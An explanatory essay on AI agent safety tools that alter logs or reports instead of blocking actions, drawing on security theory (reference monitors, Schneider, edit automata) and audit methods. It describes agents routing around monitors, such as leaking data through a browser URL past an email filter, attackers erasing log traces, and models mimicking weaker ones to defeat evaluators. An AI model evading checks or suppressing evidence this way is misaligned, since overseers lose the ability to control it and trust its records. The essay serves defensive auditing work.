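# Safety mechanisms that act on records instead of on actions in the world

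## Records, actions and the difference between them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to operate other software and carry out tasks such as issuing payments, sending emails and deleting files. Organisations that run agents set rules for them and install safety and compliance tools to apply those rules. Some of these tools act on what the agent does. Others act only on what people later read about it, such as a log entry or a figure in a monthly report, and can produce the same clean report without changing what the agent does.

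Suppose a shop's customer-service agent makes 10,000 refunds in a month. The agent may refund up to $100 without asking a manager, and 200 of the refunds are above that limit. The table shows the same month four times, each time with a different tool in place. The last column comes from the bank's ledger, which none of the tools can edit.

| Tool | What it does | Over-limit refunds in the shop's report | Over-limit refunds in the bank's ledger |
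|---|---|---|---|
| Log filter | Deletes over-limit entries from the log | 0 | 200 |
| Log validator | Rejects over-limit entries as malformed | 0 | 200 |
| Dashboard | Hides over-limit entries from the reader | 0 | 200 |
| Payment service | Refuses the over-limit payment | 0 | 0 |

With no tool, the violation rate is 2%. The rate is zero in all four reports, but in three of the four months the shop paid out as much money as before. A tool can also be misleading when it removes only some of the violations. If a filter deletes nine in ten over-limit entries, 20 remain in a log of 9,820, so the reported rate falls from 2% to about 0.2% and the agent appears to have improved tenfold.

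### What the four tools act on

The agent's request to the payment service is an *action*, something a system does that can change the world outside it. The *effect* is the change that follows, here money leaving the shop's bank account. A *record* is any stored or displayed account of an action, such as the log entry, the monthly report or the dashboard figure. The bank's ledger is also a record, but it deserves more trust because the bank writes it and the shop's agent cannot alter it. It is an *independent record*, an account of the same actions by a party outside the audited system's control.

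An *enforcement point* is the place where a system applies a rule and allows, changes or refuses something. All four tools have one, where they compare an amount with $100 and act on the result. A vendor could therefore say, with some truth, that any of them enforces the refund limit. But three of them apply the limit to log entries or lines on a screen rather than to refunds themselves.

A safety mechanism can stop an action only if its enforcement point lies on the *causal path*, the chain of steps from the system's decision to its effect. For a refund, the model decides to issue it, the surrounding software sends the request, the payment service accepts it and the bank moves the money. Writing the log entry is not one of these steps, so a mechanism that acts only on the entry cannot stop the refund, however strict its rule, and the money has often moved before the entry arrives.

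The same code can act on records alone or on actions too, depending on where it runs. If the shop changes its payment service to pay only after the validator has accepted the log entry, the validator is on the causal path, and a rejected entry means the refund isn't paid. If an engineer later finds the check too slow and moves it to run after payment, it can no longer stop a refund, though its name and its place in the compliance documents may stay the same.

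*Prevention* means that the mechanism stops the forbidden effect from occurring. *Evidence suppression* means that the effect occurs but its record is lost, altered or never created. This definition does not depend on motive, because a badly configured log collector and a fraudulent manager can leave an auditor with the same incomplete log.

### How an entry travels from agent to auditor

A log is a collection of entries, each describing one event in a computer system. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, divides log handling into generating, transmitting, storing, accessing and disposing of log data. An AI agent's log is usually generated by the *harness*, the software that runs the agent. A language model by itself only produces text; the harness turns that text into calls to tools such as a payment service,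 then records what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. A *compliance tool* is a program that helps an organisation follow a rule or show that it does. Some block actions or ask for a manager's approval, while others only read logs and turn them into reports.

When an agent issues a $340 refund, the harness writes two events in the log format of *Agentic process evidence* (2026). The first records the tool call and its arguments (the amount and the customer), and the second records the result when the call finishes. A shared identifier links the two. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would add authorisation details, including the enforcement point's decision, the matching rule and the approval status. A collector program then forwards the entries from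 the agent's machine to a central store. A reporting program counts the stored entries and draws the dashboard.

The auditor sees the entry last and may well work from a copy, since system administrators handle requests for log data from auditors and compliance officers, according to Scarfone and Souppaya. By then several programs and perhaps a few people have handled the entry, and the $340 has been gone from the account for weeks.

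### Where the evidence goes missing

Evidence of an over-limit refund can fail at any of these stages. The harness may never write the entry, the log may reject it, a program may filter it out in transit, someone may delete or hide it later, or a false entry may take its place.

Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, exactly as released and found that it left some refused replies out of its records. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness refused the reply, asked for a single call, and saved a record that contained neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, it left refused replies out of the records of 19, either for this reason or for one other. The omissions hid no violations, because the harness had refused the calls. But the records had no visible gap, so a reader who used them to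 learn what the model had tried to do would get a wrong answer.

A log can also have an entry for an action but omit the detail needed to check it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call without the query or the returned data. In the shop, this would be an entry that reads "refund issued" with no amount. All 10,000 refunds would be in the log, but nobody could tell which 200 broke the rule.

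A log validator can seem sensible and still reject important records on entry. It checks each entry against a template, for example to keep text out of a number field. Suppose the person who wrote the template knew the refund limit was $100 and made that the largest valid amount, assuming that anything higher had to be a typing error. The validator will then reject the records of refunds over the limit, which are the ones an auditor needs. It will be working as designed, and its error count may go to a technical queue that no compliance officer reads.

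Logs are filtered in transit mostly to reduce their volume, because storage costs money. Scarfone and Souppaya advise organisations to decide which events to log and which to forward. They also accept that administrators may temporarily reconfigure a log source, for instance when a failed malware attack makes it generate the same entry many times. They call this a last resort and want such changes to be as precise as possible. A less precise rule could keep dropping repeated warnings after everyone has forgotten it.

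Later loss is the most varied kind. Clean-up jobs delete old files, sometimes for good legal reasons such as privacy, and a dashboard's default view may leave out entries marked "exception". An attack is also a plausible cause. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep their log in a simple file that a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite, whereas conventional operating systems can limit programs to appending to a log file. An attacker who takes over an agent could then erase the traces of the takeover.

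A false log entry does more damage than a missing one because counting the entries doesn't reveal it. If a processing step reduces every amount above the $100 limit to $100, a $340 refund is logged as $100. The log and the bank's records both show 10,000 refunds, and only comparing the amounts reveals the difference.

Few of these failures require deception. Scarfone and Souppaya suggest several reasons why one log source might produce far less data than its peers: poor enforcement of requirements, an approved exception that needs review, human error, a shortage of storage, and possible compromise of the source. Only the last involves an attacker. They don't say how often each occurs, but there is reason to expect innocent errors of this kind to last. People would quickly investigate a fault that doubled the number of reported violations, but they rarely investigate one that removes reports,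 because the result looks like good news.

### Why sealing the log does not settle the matter

The standard defence against tampering is to seal the log. In a hash chain, each entry carries a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so a later change to one entry breaks every link after it. This protects *integrity*, the property that entries have not changed since they were written, but not *completeness*, the property that every relevant action has an entry. If the shop's filter runs before the sealing step, the chain over the remaining 9,800 entries will still verify. Dai and colleagues point out that a seal also does not establish that what the harness wrote was true.

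An auditor also can't find missing entries by demanding more detailed ones, because "no field reveals an event that was never written" (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). To verify that every external action has a log entry, the auditor must compare the log, in both directions, with an independent record in which every such action must appear. In the refund case, checking the bank's ledger against the shop's log finds payments without entries, and checking the log against the ledger finds entries without payments.

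Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every external message must pass through each keep a log. For one email, the agent's log holds a confirmation click from the chat window, and the gateway's log shows the delivery. The permission server's log is complete for the period but holds no permission that covers the message. Under the policy Zhao assumes, this contradicts the firm's claim. An auditor with only the agent's log would have seen a confirmation and could easily have missed the contradiction.

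This works only if the independent record covers every route the agent could use. If the shop's agent can also issue gift cards, the bank's ledger will not show them, so the ledger and the log can match even when the agent has issued cards without logging them.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Comparing records finds a payment only after it has been made. The principle for stopping one in time dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that one of them might be malicious. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses.

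Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker could change it. The system must always invoke it. Any programs that run without the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. Finally, it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for saying it works in all cases.

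A commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system, failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system was not an adequate monitor itself, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and Anderson took the success of several penetration exercises as sufficient evidence that it protected itself poorly.

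Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the "always invoked" requirement its current name, *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people are tempted to switch checks off. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the shop lowers the agent's limit from $500 to $100 at noon and the payment service still uses the morning's result, the $340 refund goes through.

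Applied to effects, complete mediation means that every route to a protected effect passes through the enforcement point. The payment service achieves this only if the agent has no other way to give away the shop's money. The log filter could meet all of Anderson's requirements by being small, tamper-proof and active on every entry. It would then be a faultless reference monitor for the log, but it would not stop the agent from giving the money away.

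Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend *fail-safe defaults*, meaning that a system should refuse whatever it has no explicit reason to permit. A mistake in such a system tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which people notice quickly. If a system instead permits everything except a list of exclusions, a mistake tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A payment service that cannot read the refund limit should therefore refuse the refund, even if customers complain.

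*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies both principles to AI agents, with checks at seven points between when an agent forms a plan and when the audit record is written. The design governs what an agent may do but does not change the model's own behaviour. Similarly, the shop's payment service stops 200 payments without making the agent less likely to request them.

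Tallam also objects to checks that look at one request at a time, because a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. Three refunds of $100 and one of $40 are each within the limit, but they total $340. If the shop's real aim was to cap the total a customer receives, there could be a failure even where the bank's column shows zero. Whether a mechanism can catch this depends on what it stores about earlier requests. Formal theory gives further results on which rules any checkpoint can enforce.

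### Controls that detect and do not prevent

A safety mechanism that doesn't intervene in an action can still be legitimate and useful. Auditors have long distinguished *preventive controls* from *detective controls*. In PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing US public companies' internal controls, preventive controls are meant to keep errors or fraud from occurring, and detective controls are meant to find those that have already occurred. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, its rulebook for federal agencies, tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-effective. It adds that the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how quickly the problems it finds are corrected.

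*Key Terms*, an auditing glossary from McGraw Hill, gives a bank reconciliation by someone who does not handle the cash as an example of a detective control. Suppose the shop's bookkeeper compares the bank's ledger with the refund rules every Friday. If nobody acts on the findings, the bookkeeper prevents none of the month's 200 over-limit refunds, but the report counts 200, matching the ledger. When the payment service enforces the refund limit, the report and the ledger both show zero over-limit refunds. With the filter, the validator or the dashboard, the report shows zero while the ledger shows 200.

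An accurate count can also help people prevent later violations. A manager who learns of 50 over-limit refunds in the first week may withdraw the agent's access before the second week. Evidence suppression also hides the refunds from the manager, so it can leave the shop worse off than if it had installed no tool and just read its log.

Saltzer and Schroeder use the term *compromise recording* for the idea that reliably recording a breach could substitute for preventing it. Their example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but the cabinet will be visibly damaged, so the next user will know. They thought that computer systems rarely used this approach because a clever attacker can undo the damage, including internal records of tampering. A detective control therefore depends on its evidence surviving. If breaches were filtered out of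 a log, a bookkeeper working from it would report zero breaches in good faith.

Under PCAOB rules, an auditor must test a control directly to determine whether it is effective, and may not infer this from other checks that found no misstatements. Even if the bank's ledger is accurate, a month with no over-limit refunds does not establish that the payment service would have blocked one, because the agent may never have attempted one.

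## What a mechanism can enforce: formal theory

An enforcement point on the causal path receives requests one at a time and has no information about later ones, so it can enforce only some rules, however good its code is. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) presented the first formal model of such a mechanism, and computer scientists have been working out which rules such mechanisms can enforce ever since. The theory covers mechanisms that act on a program's actions, but it also shows what changes when the same mechanism acts on a log.

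### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider treats a run of a program as a sequence of steps, and a *security policy* as a rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. A *monitor* checks each step just before the program takes it, then either allows the step or terminates the program. Firewalls are monitors in this sense, and so is the reference monitor that Anderson proposed in 1972.

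The monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far and the next one. Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet for such a monitor to enforce it. Whether a run complies must depend on that run alone, not on other runs the program could have made. Once a run violates the policy, no later step may make it compliant, because the program might stop before taking that step. And each violation must occur after a finite number of steps, so that the monitor has a point at which to halt the program. A policy that meets these conditions is a *safety property*, which computer scientists paraphrase as "nothing bad ever happens", and a monitor that can only halt programs can enforce only safety properties.

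A ban on opening certain files is a safety property, but a guarantee that every paying customer will eventually get the goods is not, because the goods may always still be on their way and no single step breaks the guarantee. After the seller takes payment, a monitor can block every action except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Rules against leaking secrets are not safety properties either, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. A monitor can stop leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property, and that rule may also block harmless behaviour.

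One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor for this rule has two states. It starts in "no file read", where it permits everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read", where it permits every step except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it. Schneider calls this kind of machine a *security automaton*.

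An automaton's state can hold more than a yes or a no. For example, it can store how much each customer has already received, which lets the automaton limit the total. This answers Tallam's objection to checking requests one at a time, but it requires some memory.

Schneider's construction also assumes that the monitor can stop the program, that the program cannot alter the monitor's memory, and that the monitor's input matches what the program really does. For the last assumption, Schneider points to complete mediation. To save time, a designer may forward only the steps that would change the monitor's state, but Schneider warns that a program can then defeat the monitor by corrupting the filter that selects those steps. If a monitor took its input from a log, a badly configured log collector could cause the same failure by accident.

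### Monitors that suppress and insert actions

If an email agent attempts one forbidden message, its operator would probably prefer to block that message and keep the agent running, rather than halt the agent. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) allows for this by modelling a monitor as an editor, which takes in the sequence of actions a program attempts and outputs the sequence that takes place. A *truncation automaton* can only cut the sequence off, much like Schneider's monitor. A *suppression automaton* can also drop a single action and let the program continue, and an *insertion automaton* can add actions of its own. An *edit automaton* can do all of these.

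They require two properties of any monitor. *Soundness* means that its output always obeys the policy. *Transparency* means that it preserves the meaning of sequences that already obey the policy. Soundness alone is easy to achieve if, as their model assumes, a program that does nothing breaks no rule, because the monitor can then simply block every action.

In a 2005 follow-up, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved that edit automata can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. One example is the rule that a program that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce this rule, because the audit may always come later. An edit automaton can hold back all actions while making them appear to the program to have succeeded, then release them once the audit arrives.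 Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

The technique has a limit that matters for AI agents. A monitor cannot simulate sending an email and then wait to see how the program uses the reply before deciding whether to send it, because no real reply will come until the email is sent. The monitor can still block the email, but it must decide using only the information available beforehand.

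### The same edit applied to a log

An agent attempts a sequence of actions σ, and a monitor M edits it into M(σ). P(x) means that the sequence x obeys the policy. If M is sound, P(M(σ)) is true for every σ. The table compares two positions for the same M, on the assumption that the harness logs everything that happens.

| | M edits the actions | M edits the log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts | σ | σ |
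| The world receives | M(σ) | σ |
| The log contains | M(σ) | M(σ) |
| M guarantees that the policy holds for | the actions and the log | the log |

Ligatti and colleagues treat the monitor's output as what the outside world can observe and its input as something the world never receives, so an action that the monitor M suppresses does not happen. When M edits the log instead, it doesn't intercept the agent's actions, and the executed sequence is σ. M's code and the proof that its output obeys the policy P are the same in both cases, but in the second the proof shows only that the log, M(σ), satisfies P, and the executed sequence may still violate it.

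Transparency makes this worse. Under its strictest version, a transparent M leaves every compliant sequence unchanged, so if it edits a log, the original sequence must have broken the policy. A log filter of this kind therefore reliably detects violations, but it only removes the entries that show them. An engineer could make it a useful alarm by copying the removed entries to an auditor.

Suppose the rule forbids sending after reading, and an agent reads a confidential file and then emails an outsider. An edit automaton on the causal path allows the read and suppresses the email. A log filter can produce the same log by deleting the entry for the email, even though the email was sent. It can instead delete the entry for the read, so that the log shows only an email, which breaks no rule. An auditor who then compares the log with the mail gateway's records will find that every email has an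 entry. The auditor would also need an independent record of file access to detect the violation.

A monitor on the causal path could not have used that second method, because the read was harmless when it occurred and nobody yet knew that an email would follow. An editor of records can remove a step after seeing its consequences, and it can insert an audit that nobody performed. The limits that Schneider and Ligatti and colleagues proved for monitors do not apply to it. It can make a log satisfy rules that no monitor could enforce in the world. For example, it can make a log satisfy the rule that every paying customer gets the goods by deleting the records of customers who paid and never got them.

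### Actions that a monitor can observe but not control

Schneider noticed that even some safety properties are unenforceable. For example, a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, because it can stop a program but cannot stop time from passing. In 2012, *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, built this observation into the theory. It divides actions into *controllable* ones, which the mechanism can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can detect but not prevent, even if they break the policy.

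Two of their examples are similar timing rules, but a monitor that works by halting the system can enforce only the first. That rule forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can observe both and refuse logins until enough time has passed. The second rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. After three ticks of the clock without a delivery, the system still complies, but the fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick.

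Basin and colleagues proved exactly when enforcement of this kind is possible. A policy is enforceable if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Every violating run has a point, not ending in an only observable action, after which no continuation can comply.
2. An algorithm can decide whether a finite sequence of actions is the beginning of some compliant run.
3. A system that has done nothing yet complies.

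If a tool reads each log entry only after the action has taken place, every action in the log is only observable to the tool. The first condition then allows the point of no return only at the start of the run, before any action. But the third condition requires the system to comply at that point, so a violating run cannot exist. The tool can therefore enforce only rules that no possible run of the system would break anyway. Better rules or a better classifier would not change this.

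The same tool may be able to control later actions. If it suspends the agent's access when it reads an entry for a forbidden payment, it can enforce a rule such as "no payments for an hour after a forbidden one". This rule has the same structure as the login rule, with the forbidden payment in place of the failure. For an agent that makes hundreds of payments an hour, it could prevent most of the loss. The tool's description should say that it limits what happens after a violation, since the payment that triggers it has already gone out.

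Basin and colleagues showed that when a policy is written as a finite-state automaton, which has a fixed number of states, an algorithm can determine whether the policy is enforceable and, if it is, construct the mechanism. No algorithm can determine enforceability for every policy written as a pushdown automaton, which adds an unlimited stack of memory. A company could therefore check, for many practical rules, whether a tool can enforce them before installing it. The result would also help the company interpret a dashboard showing that every delivery met its deadline. If a halting monitor is the only control, it cannot have enforced the deadlines. The deliveries may have been on time anyway, or late ones may be missing from the figures.

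### Agreement between the record and what happened

A guard on the causal path can also fail if it relies on a misleading record. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) examines this problem for AI agents. In its main example, an agent helping a woman named Oma renew her passport checks her draft application and stores the result "ready". Oma then edits a required field. The stored result is still true of the old draft, but it does not justify marking the new one as ready.

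In their model a *safeguard* accepts or rejects each action that the system proposes. Their Theorem 11.1 gives three conditions which together guarantee that the system's own actions comply:

1. The safeguard accepts an action only if the action passes all of the required checks.
2. The policy permits every action that passes those checks.
3. The record of each step agrees with what the component that produced it really returned and did.

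If all three hold, every action the safeguard lets through is permitted and has an accurate record. The guarantee does not cover users or events in the environment.

The third condition distinguishes a guard on actions from a guard on descriptions. Suppose an agent proposes emailing confidential text to a colleague, and the guard approves the recipient because the policy permits internal mail. The mail service then expands the address into a mailing list that includes customers, while the record still names only the colleague. Confidential text has left the company, even though the guard applied its checks correctly and nobody tampered with the log. A log validator could meet the first two conditions for every entry it receives without guaranteeing the third.

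Alglave and Cousot also ask when a guard can decide correctly in every case. Let w be a possible state of the world, obs(w) the information the guard receives in that state, and A(w) the statement that the proposed action is acceptable there. A guard that must never accept an unacceptable action can accept on a given observation only if A(w) is true in *every* possible state that produces that observation. By their Theorem 11.3, a guard can accept all acceptable actions and no others if and only if no two states have the same obs(w) but different values of A(w).

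In the passport case, the draft may be the one Oma confirmed, or she may have edited it since without anything recording the change. If the guard receives only the readiness service's output, it cannot distinguish these two states, so it must accept in both or refuse in both. The safe choice is to refuse. A service that observes edits would give the guard different information in the two states, which more computation on the same trace cannot do.

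This result shows how tampering with records can damage prevention elsewhere. Suppose a guard enforces the rule against sending email after reading a confidential file by checking the log for past reads. An engineer sets the collector to drop file-read entries because there are millions of them. The guard now receives the same empty history whether or not the agent has opened the file. It must either block all email, which the company will not tolerate for long, or allow emails it should stop. This happens even though the guard is on the causal path and its code is correct.

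Alglave and Cousot built a software library that applies their checks before an action runs. In one test, a user confirmed a draft and asked for a PDF export. A matching case was the same except that someone edited the draft after the confirmation. A narrower check, which covered only permissions and agreement with the component's result, accepted both. The full check accepted the confirmed draft and rejected the edited one before the export ran. In a separate set of eight constructed cases, the full check accepted all three valid cases and rejected all five invalid ones, while the narrower check accepted four of the invalid ones. Alglave and Cousot wrote the cases themselves and used no live model. The tests confirm that the checks work as designed at one boundary, but not that the three conditions hold throughout an application, which remains the builder's responsibility.

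### Finding the causal path by intervention

The theorems assume that someone knows where a mechanism acts, but a buyer or auditor often does not. A causal graph makes this testable. In the graph, one arrow runs from the agent's decision to its action, and two more run from the action to its effect and to the record. A preventive mechanism has an arrow into the chain between decision and effect, while a mechanism that suppresses evidence has an arrow into the record. If that is its only arrow, the graph contains no path from the mechanism to the effect.

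Now suppose that an experimenter can switch the mechanism on or off. Write M = 1 for on and M = 0 for off, and let E be the forbidden effect. The notation do(M = 1) means that the experimenter sets the switch, as opposed to finding it already on. The distinction matters because a company may install a tool first in its most careful department, and a simple comparison would then credit the tool with that department's good habits. The mechanism is on the causal path to E if switching it changes the probability of E:

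P(E | do(M = 1)) ≠ P(E | do(M = 0))

A mechanism prevents an event E if E is less likely with the mechanism on because the mechanism stops the action. If the mechanism only suppresses evidence, E is equally likely with it on or off, but the record is less likely to show a violation.

An operator who knows that a monitor is running may instruct the agent more carefully, so violations can fall even if the monitor can't stop anything. To separate this deterrence from blocking, the definition should also require the experimenter to fix the attempt by making the same forbidden request with the mechanism on and off. Only a blocking mechanism will then make a difference, because the attempt no longer depends on anyone's caution.

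A result of "no difference" also needs interpretation. If two mechanisms on the path would each block the request, switching one off changes nothing because the other still blocks it. A trial with no forbidden requests is uninformative too.

The next table shows what to expect when someone switches on each kind of mechanism, if the agent keeps the same goals. The "watched route" is the one the mechanism covers, such as the email tool.

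| What the mechanism does | Forbidden effects by the watched route | Forbidden effects by all routes | Violations in the system's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Evidence suppression | No change | No change | Fall |
| Detection only | No change at first | No change at first | No change, or a rise |
| Displacement to another route | Fall | Little or no change | Fall |

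The system's own record improves in every row except detection, where finding more violations can make the system look worse. A company that judges its safety tools by the reported violation rate may therefore undervalue a detector that reports accurately. An independent record of the watched route can distinguish prevention from suppression, but identifying displacement requires records of the other routes.

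Real mechanisms can combine these patterns. Suppose that without a tool an agent sends 100 forbidden emails a month, all of which appear in the log. With the tool on, the tool blocks 30 of them and deletes the log entries for 50 of the 70 that are sent. The log then shows 20 violations, a fall of 80%, but the agent actually sent 70, a fall of 30%.

Displacement depends on how the monitor defines actions as much as on how the agent behaves. Schneider's rule against sending after reading works only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way to send. Schneider warns that there may be many ways, some deep in the program. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives a modern example. An agent has tools for email, database queries and web browsing, and a filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive data. The agent puts the data into a web address and opens it with the browser, which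 the filter does not cover. The email record is accurate and shows no violation, and an independent record from the mail server would match it.

### Whether monitoring is governance

McCann, of the software company Mashin, uses that example to argue more broadly that every system that acts has one boundary around what it can do and another around what its rules cover. Abilities the rules don't cover create risk, and rules about abilities the system lacks are "theater". McCann proposes making the two boundaries coincide. Programs could only describe the actions they want, and a single component would check each description and carry it out, which provides complete mediation by construction. McCann acknowledges that most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding to achieve this, and that a system built this way will enforce a bad policy as faithfully as a good one.

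Part of McCann's argument rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability. It shows that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as compliance with a policy. This is a serious obstacle to certifying arbitrary programs in advance. The argument is weaker when McCann extends it to runtime monitors. A monitor of Schneider's type checks each action as the program attempts it, so it doesn't need to predict what the program will do. Such checks are possible whenever an algorithm can test the sequence of actions so far. McCann's own design relies on the same fact, since it checks each requested action without analysing the program.

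McCann argues against monitoring because a monitor that only observes can find some violations afterwards but cannot prevent them. If it gains the power to block, McCann writes, "it is no longer a monitor" and becomes a governance boundary. For a single effect, this agrees with Basin and colleagues' theorem. The dispute with anyone who says "our monitor blocks things" is therefore about vocabulary. Schneider, like Ligatti and colleagues, uses "monitor" for a mechanism that blocks. Whatever a product is called, it is an enforcement point for an effect only if it can stop the action.

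McCann also argues that small gaps in coverage add up. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways to act and each action is independent, the chance that at least one of n actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000. These figures count every uncovered action, including permitted ones. If 1% of actions were forbidden, independently of coverage, the chance of at least one uncovered violation in 1,000 actions would be about 10%. But assuming independence could understate the risk from an agent that looks for a way around a refusal, because it might find the gap quickly and use it every time.

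The same arithmetic applies to enforcement points. In *Faramesh*, a paper from a company that has built an enforcement point, Fatmi (2026) also holds that observability tools record effects but cannot prevent them. Fatmi describes a "non-bypassable" boundary where an action runs only with a signed permit, and reports that none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool got past it. But Fatmi also defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid permit, and reports 0.9993 for normal operation, which means about 7 attempts in 10,000 ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests in the test software. Even so, the figure is a reason to measure complete mediation in a running system rather than infer it from the design.

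McCann is right that a separate log can diverge from what a system did, but goes too far in claiming that the two "cannot diverge" if the record is part of execution. A component that carries out actions can reliably record its own decision, but the effect may depend on another system, such as a mail server or a bank. It is safer to treat agreement between record and result as a condition that someone has to establish, as Alglave and Cousot do.

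The strongest reply to McCann is that detection can change later decisions. As in the refund case, an accurate count can lead a manager to withdraw the agent's access. A company that expects an auditor to find violations also has a reason to install a real block. In the causal graph, this adds an arrow from the record, through the people who read it, to later decisions. Monitoring can then reduce future effects even though it can't stop present ones, so "observation is not governance" holds for an individual action but is too strong for an organisation over time. The reply doesn't help with a harm that is irreversible the first time it occurs, and it fails if a filter on the log removes this arrow.

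## What an auditor can infer from records: proofs and incentive models

An accurate count of violations can change what people decide next, but only if they can tell it from a doctored one. Suppose the shop installs a new tool, and over-limit refunds in its log fall by 90%, from 200 a month to 20. An auditor considers two explanations. Either the tool refuses nine in ten over-limit refunds, or it deletes the entries for nine in ten of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far the log should move the odds between prevention and suppression:

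odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | prevention) / P(evidence | suppression)

Suppose the auditor starts out thinking prevention is three times as likely as the other explanation, because the vendor has a good reputation. The 90% fall has the same probability under both explanations, perhaps 0.8. The ratio of those probabilities is 1, so after reading the whole log the auditor still has odds of 3 to 1, based only on the vendor's reputation. A 99% fall wouldn't change the odds either if it were equally likely under both explanations.

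An auditor can distinguish the two explanations better with a small sample from the bank's independent ledger than with the shop's entire log. About 0.2% of the refunds that the bank paid are over the limit under prevention, while the figure is still 2% under suppression. If the auditor draws 300 of these refunds at random, the chance that none is over the limit is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 0.55, under prevention, and 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.0023, under suppression. Finding none would therefore raise the odds in favour of prevention from 3 to 1 to about 700 to 1. Finding six, the average number under suppression, would make the odds about 1,600 to 1 in favour of suppression.

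### Claims that records can settle

Zhao proves when a set of records can justify a yes-or-no verdict, whereas even extreme odds leave some doubt. The method starts with the wording of the claim, which Zhao calls *auditable* if it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it (which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers), and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

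In Zhao's hypothetical case, the claim that a person approves every external email also needs rewriting. The new claim is that every external email the agent sent with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a *grant*, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment and that a signed-in person approved before the email was sent. The new claim is weaker because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. A customer who read only the original claim might not expect either limitation.

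An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that an action within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if the records show that they captured every such action and that all of them complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. In one of Zhao's examples, the agent's log lists no grant for an email, and the server that issues grants lost its log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao's verdict is *undecidable*, because a grant may have existed without appearing in the surviving records. The lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

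### Two histories with the same records

The proofs use the following model. The *audited party* is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own log and may sign it. Its log may omit real actions but contains no invented ones. The mail gateway is an example of an *independent writer*, a system that the audited party does not control and that keeps an accurate log of everything passing through it. A *world* is one possible history of the period, including the records it leaves. A verdict rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

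Suppose the agent's log lists emails a and b, each with a valid grant. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent email c without a grant and left it out of the log. The claim that every email sent had a valid grant is true in the first case and false in the second, but an auditor with only the agent's log sees the same two entries in both. A sound rule must then return "undecidable" (Zhao, Lemma 1). Because the records are the same, the rule must return the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second while "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

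This is the auditor's version of Alglave and Cousot's theorem that a guard must refuse an action if it cannot distinguish a state where the action is acceptable from one where it isn't. A third version concerns tests of what AI models can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a model can exactly reproduce the behaviour of a weaker one, no evaluator who relies on behaviour alone can tell the two apart. The stronger model only has to match the weaker one on the distinctions the evaluator draws, and need not be more capable than the evaluator in general. Harder test questions may induce a model to show more, but they do not enable the evaluator to draw finer distinctions.

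Refuting a claim is much easier than supporting it. Zhao's Proposition 1 assumes that the records show an email within the claim's scope, and that the grant log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant for that email. The model rules out fabricated email records, so the agent must have sent the email. Because the log is complete, no grant covered it, and the claim is false in every world with these records. One such email is enough to refute the claim even if half of the month's other records are missing, but to support the claim, the auditor must account for every email the agent sent.

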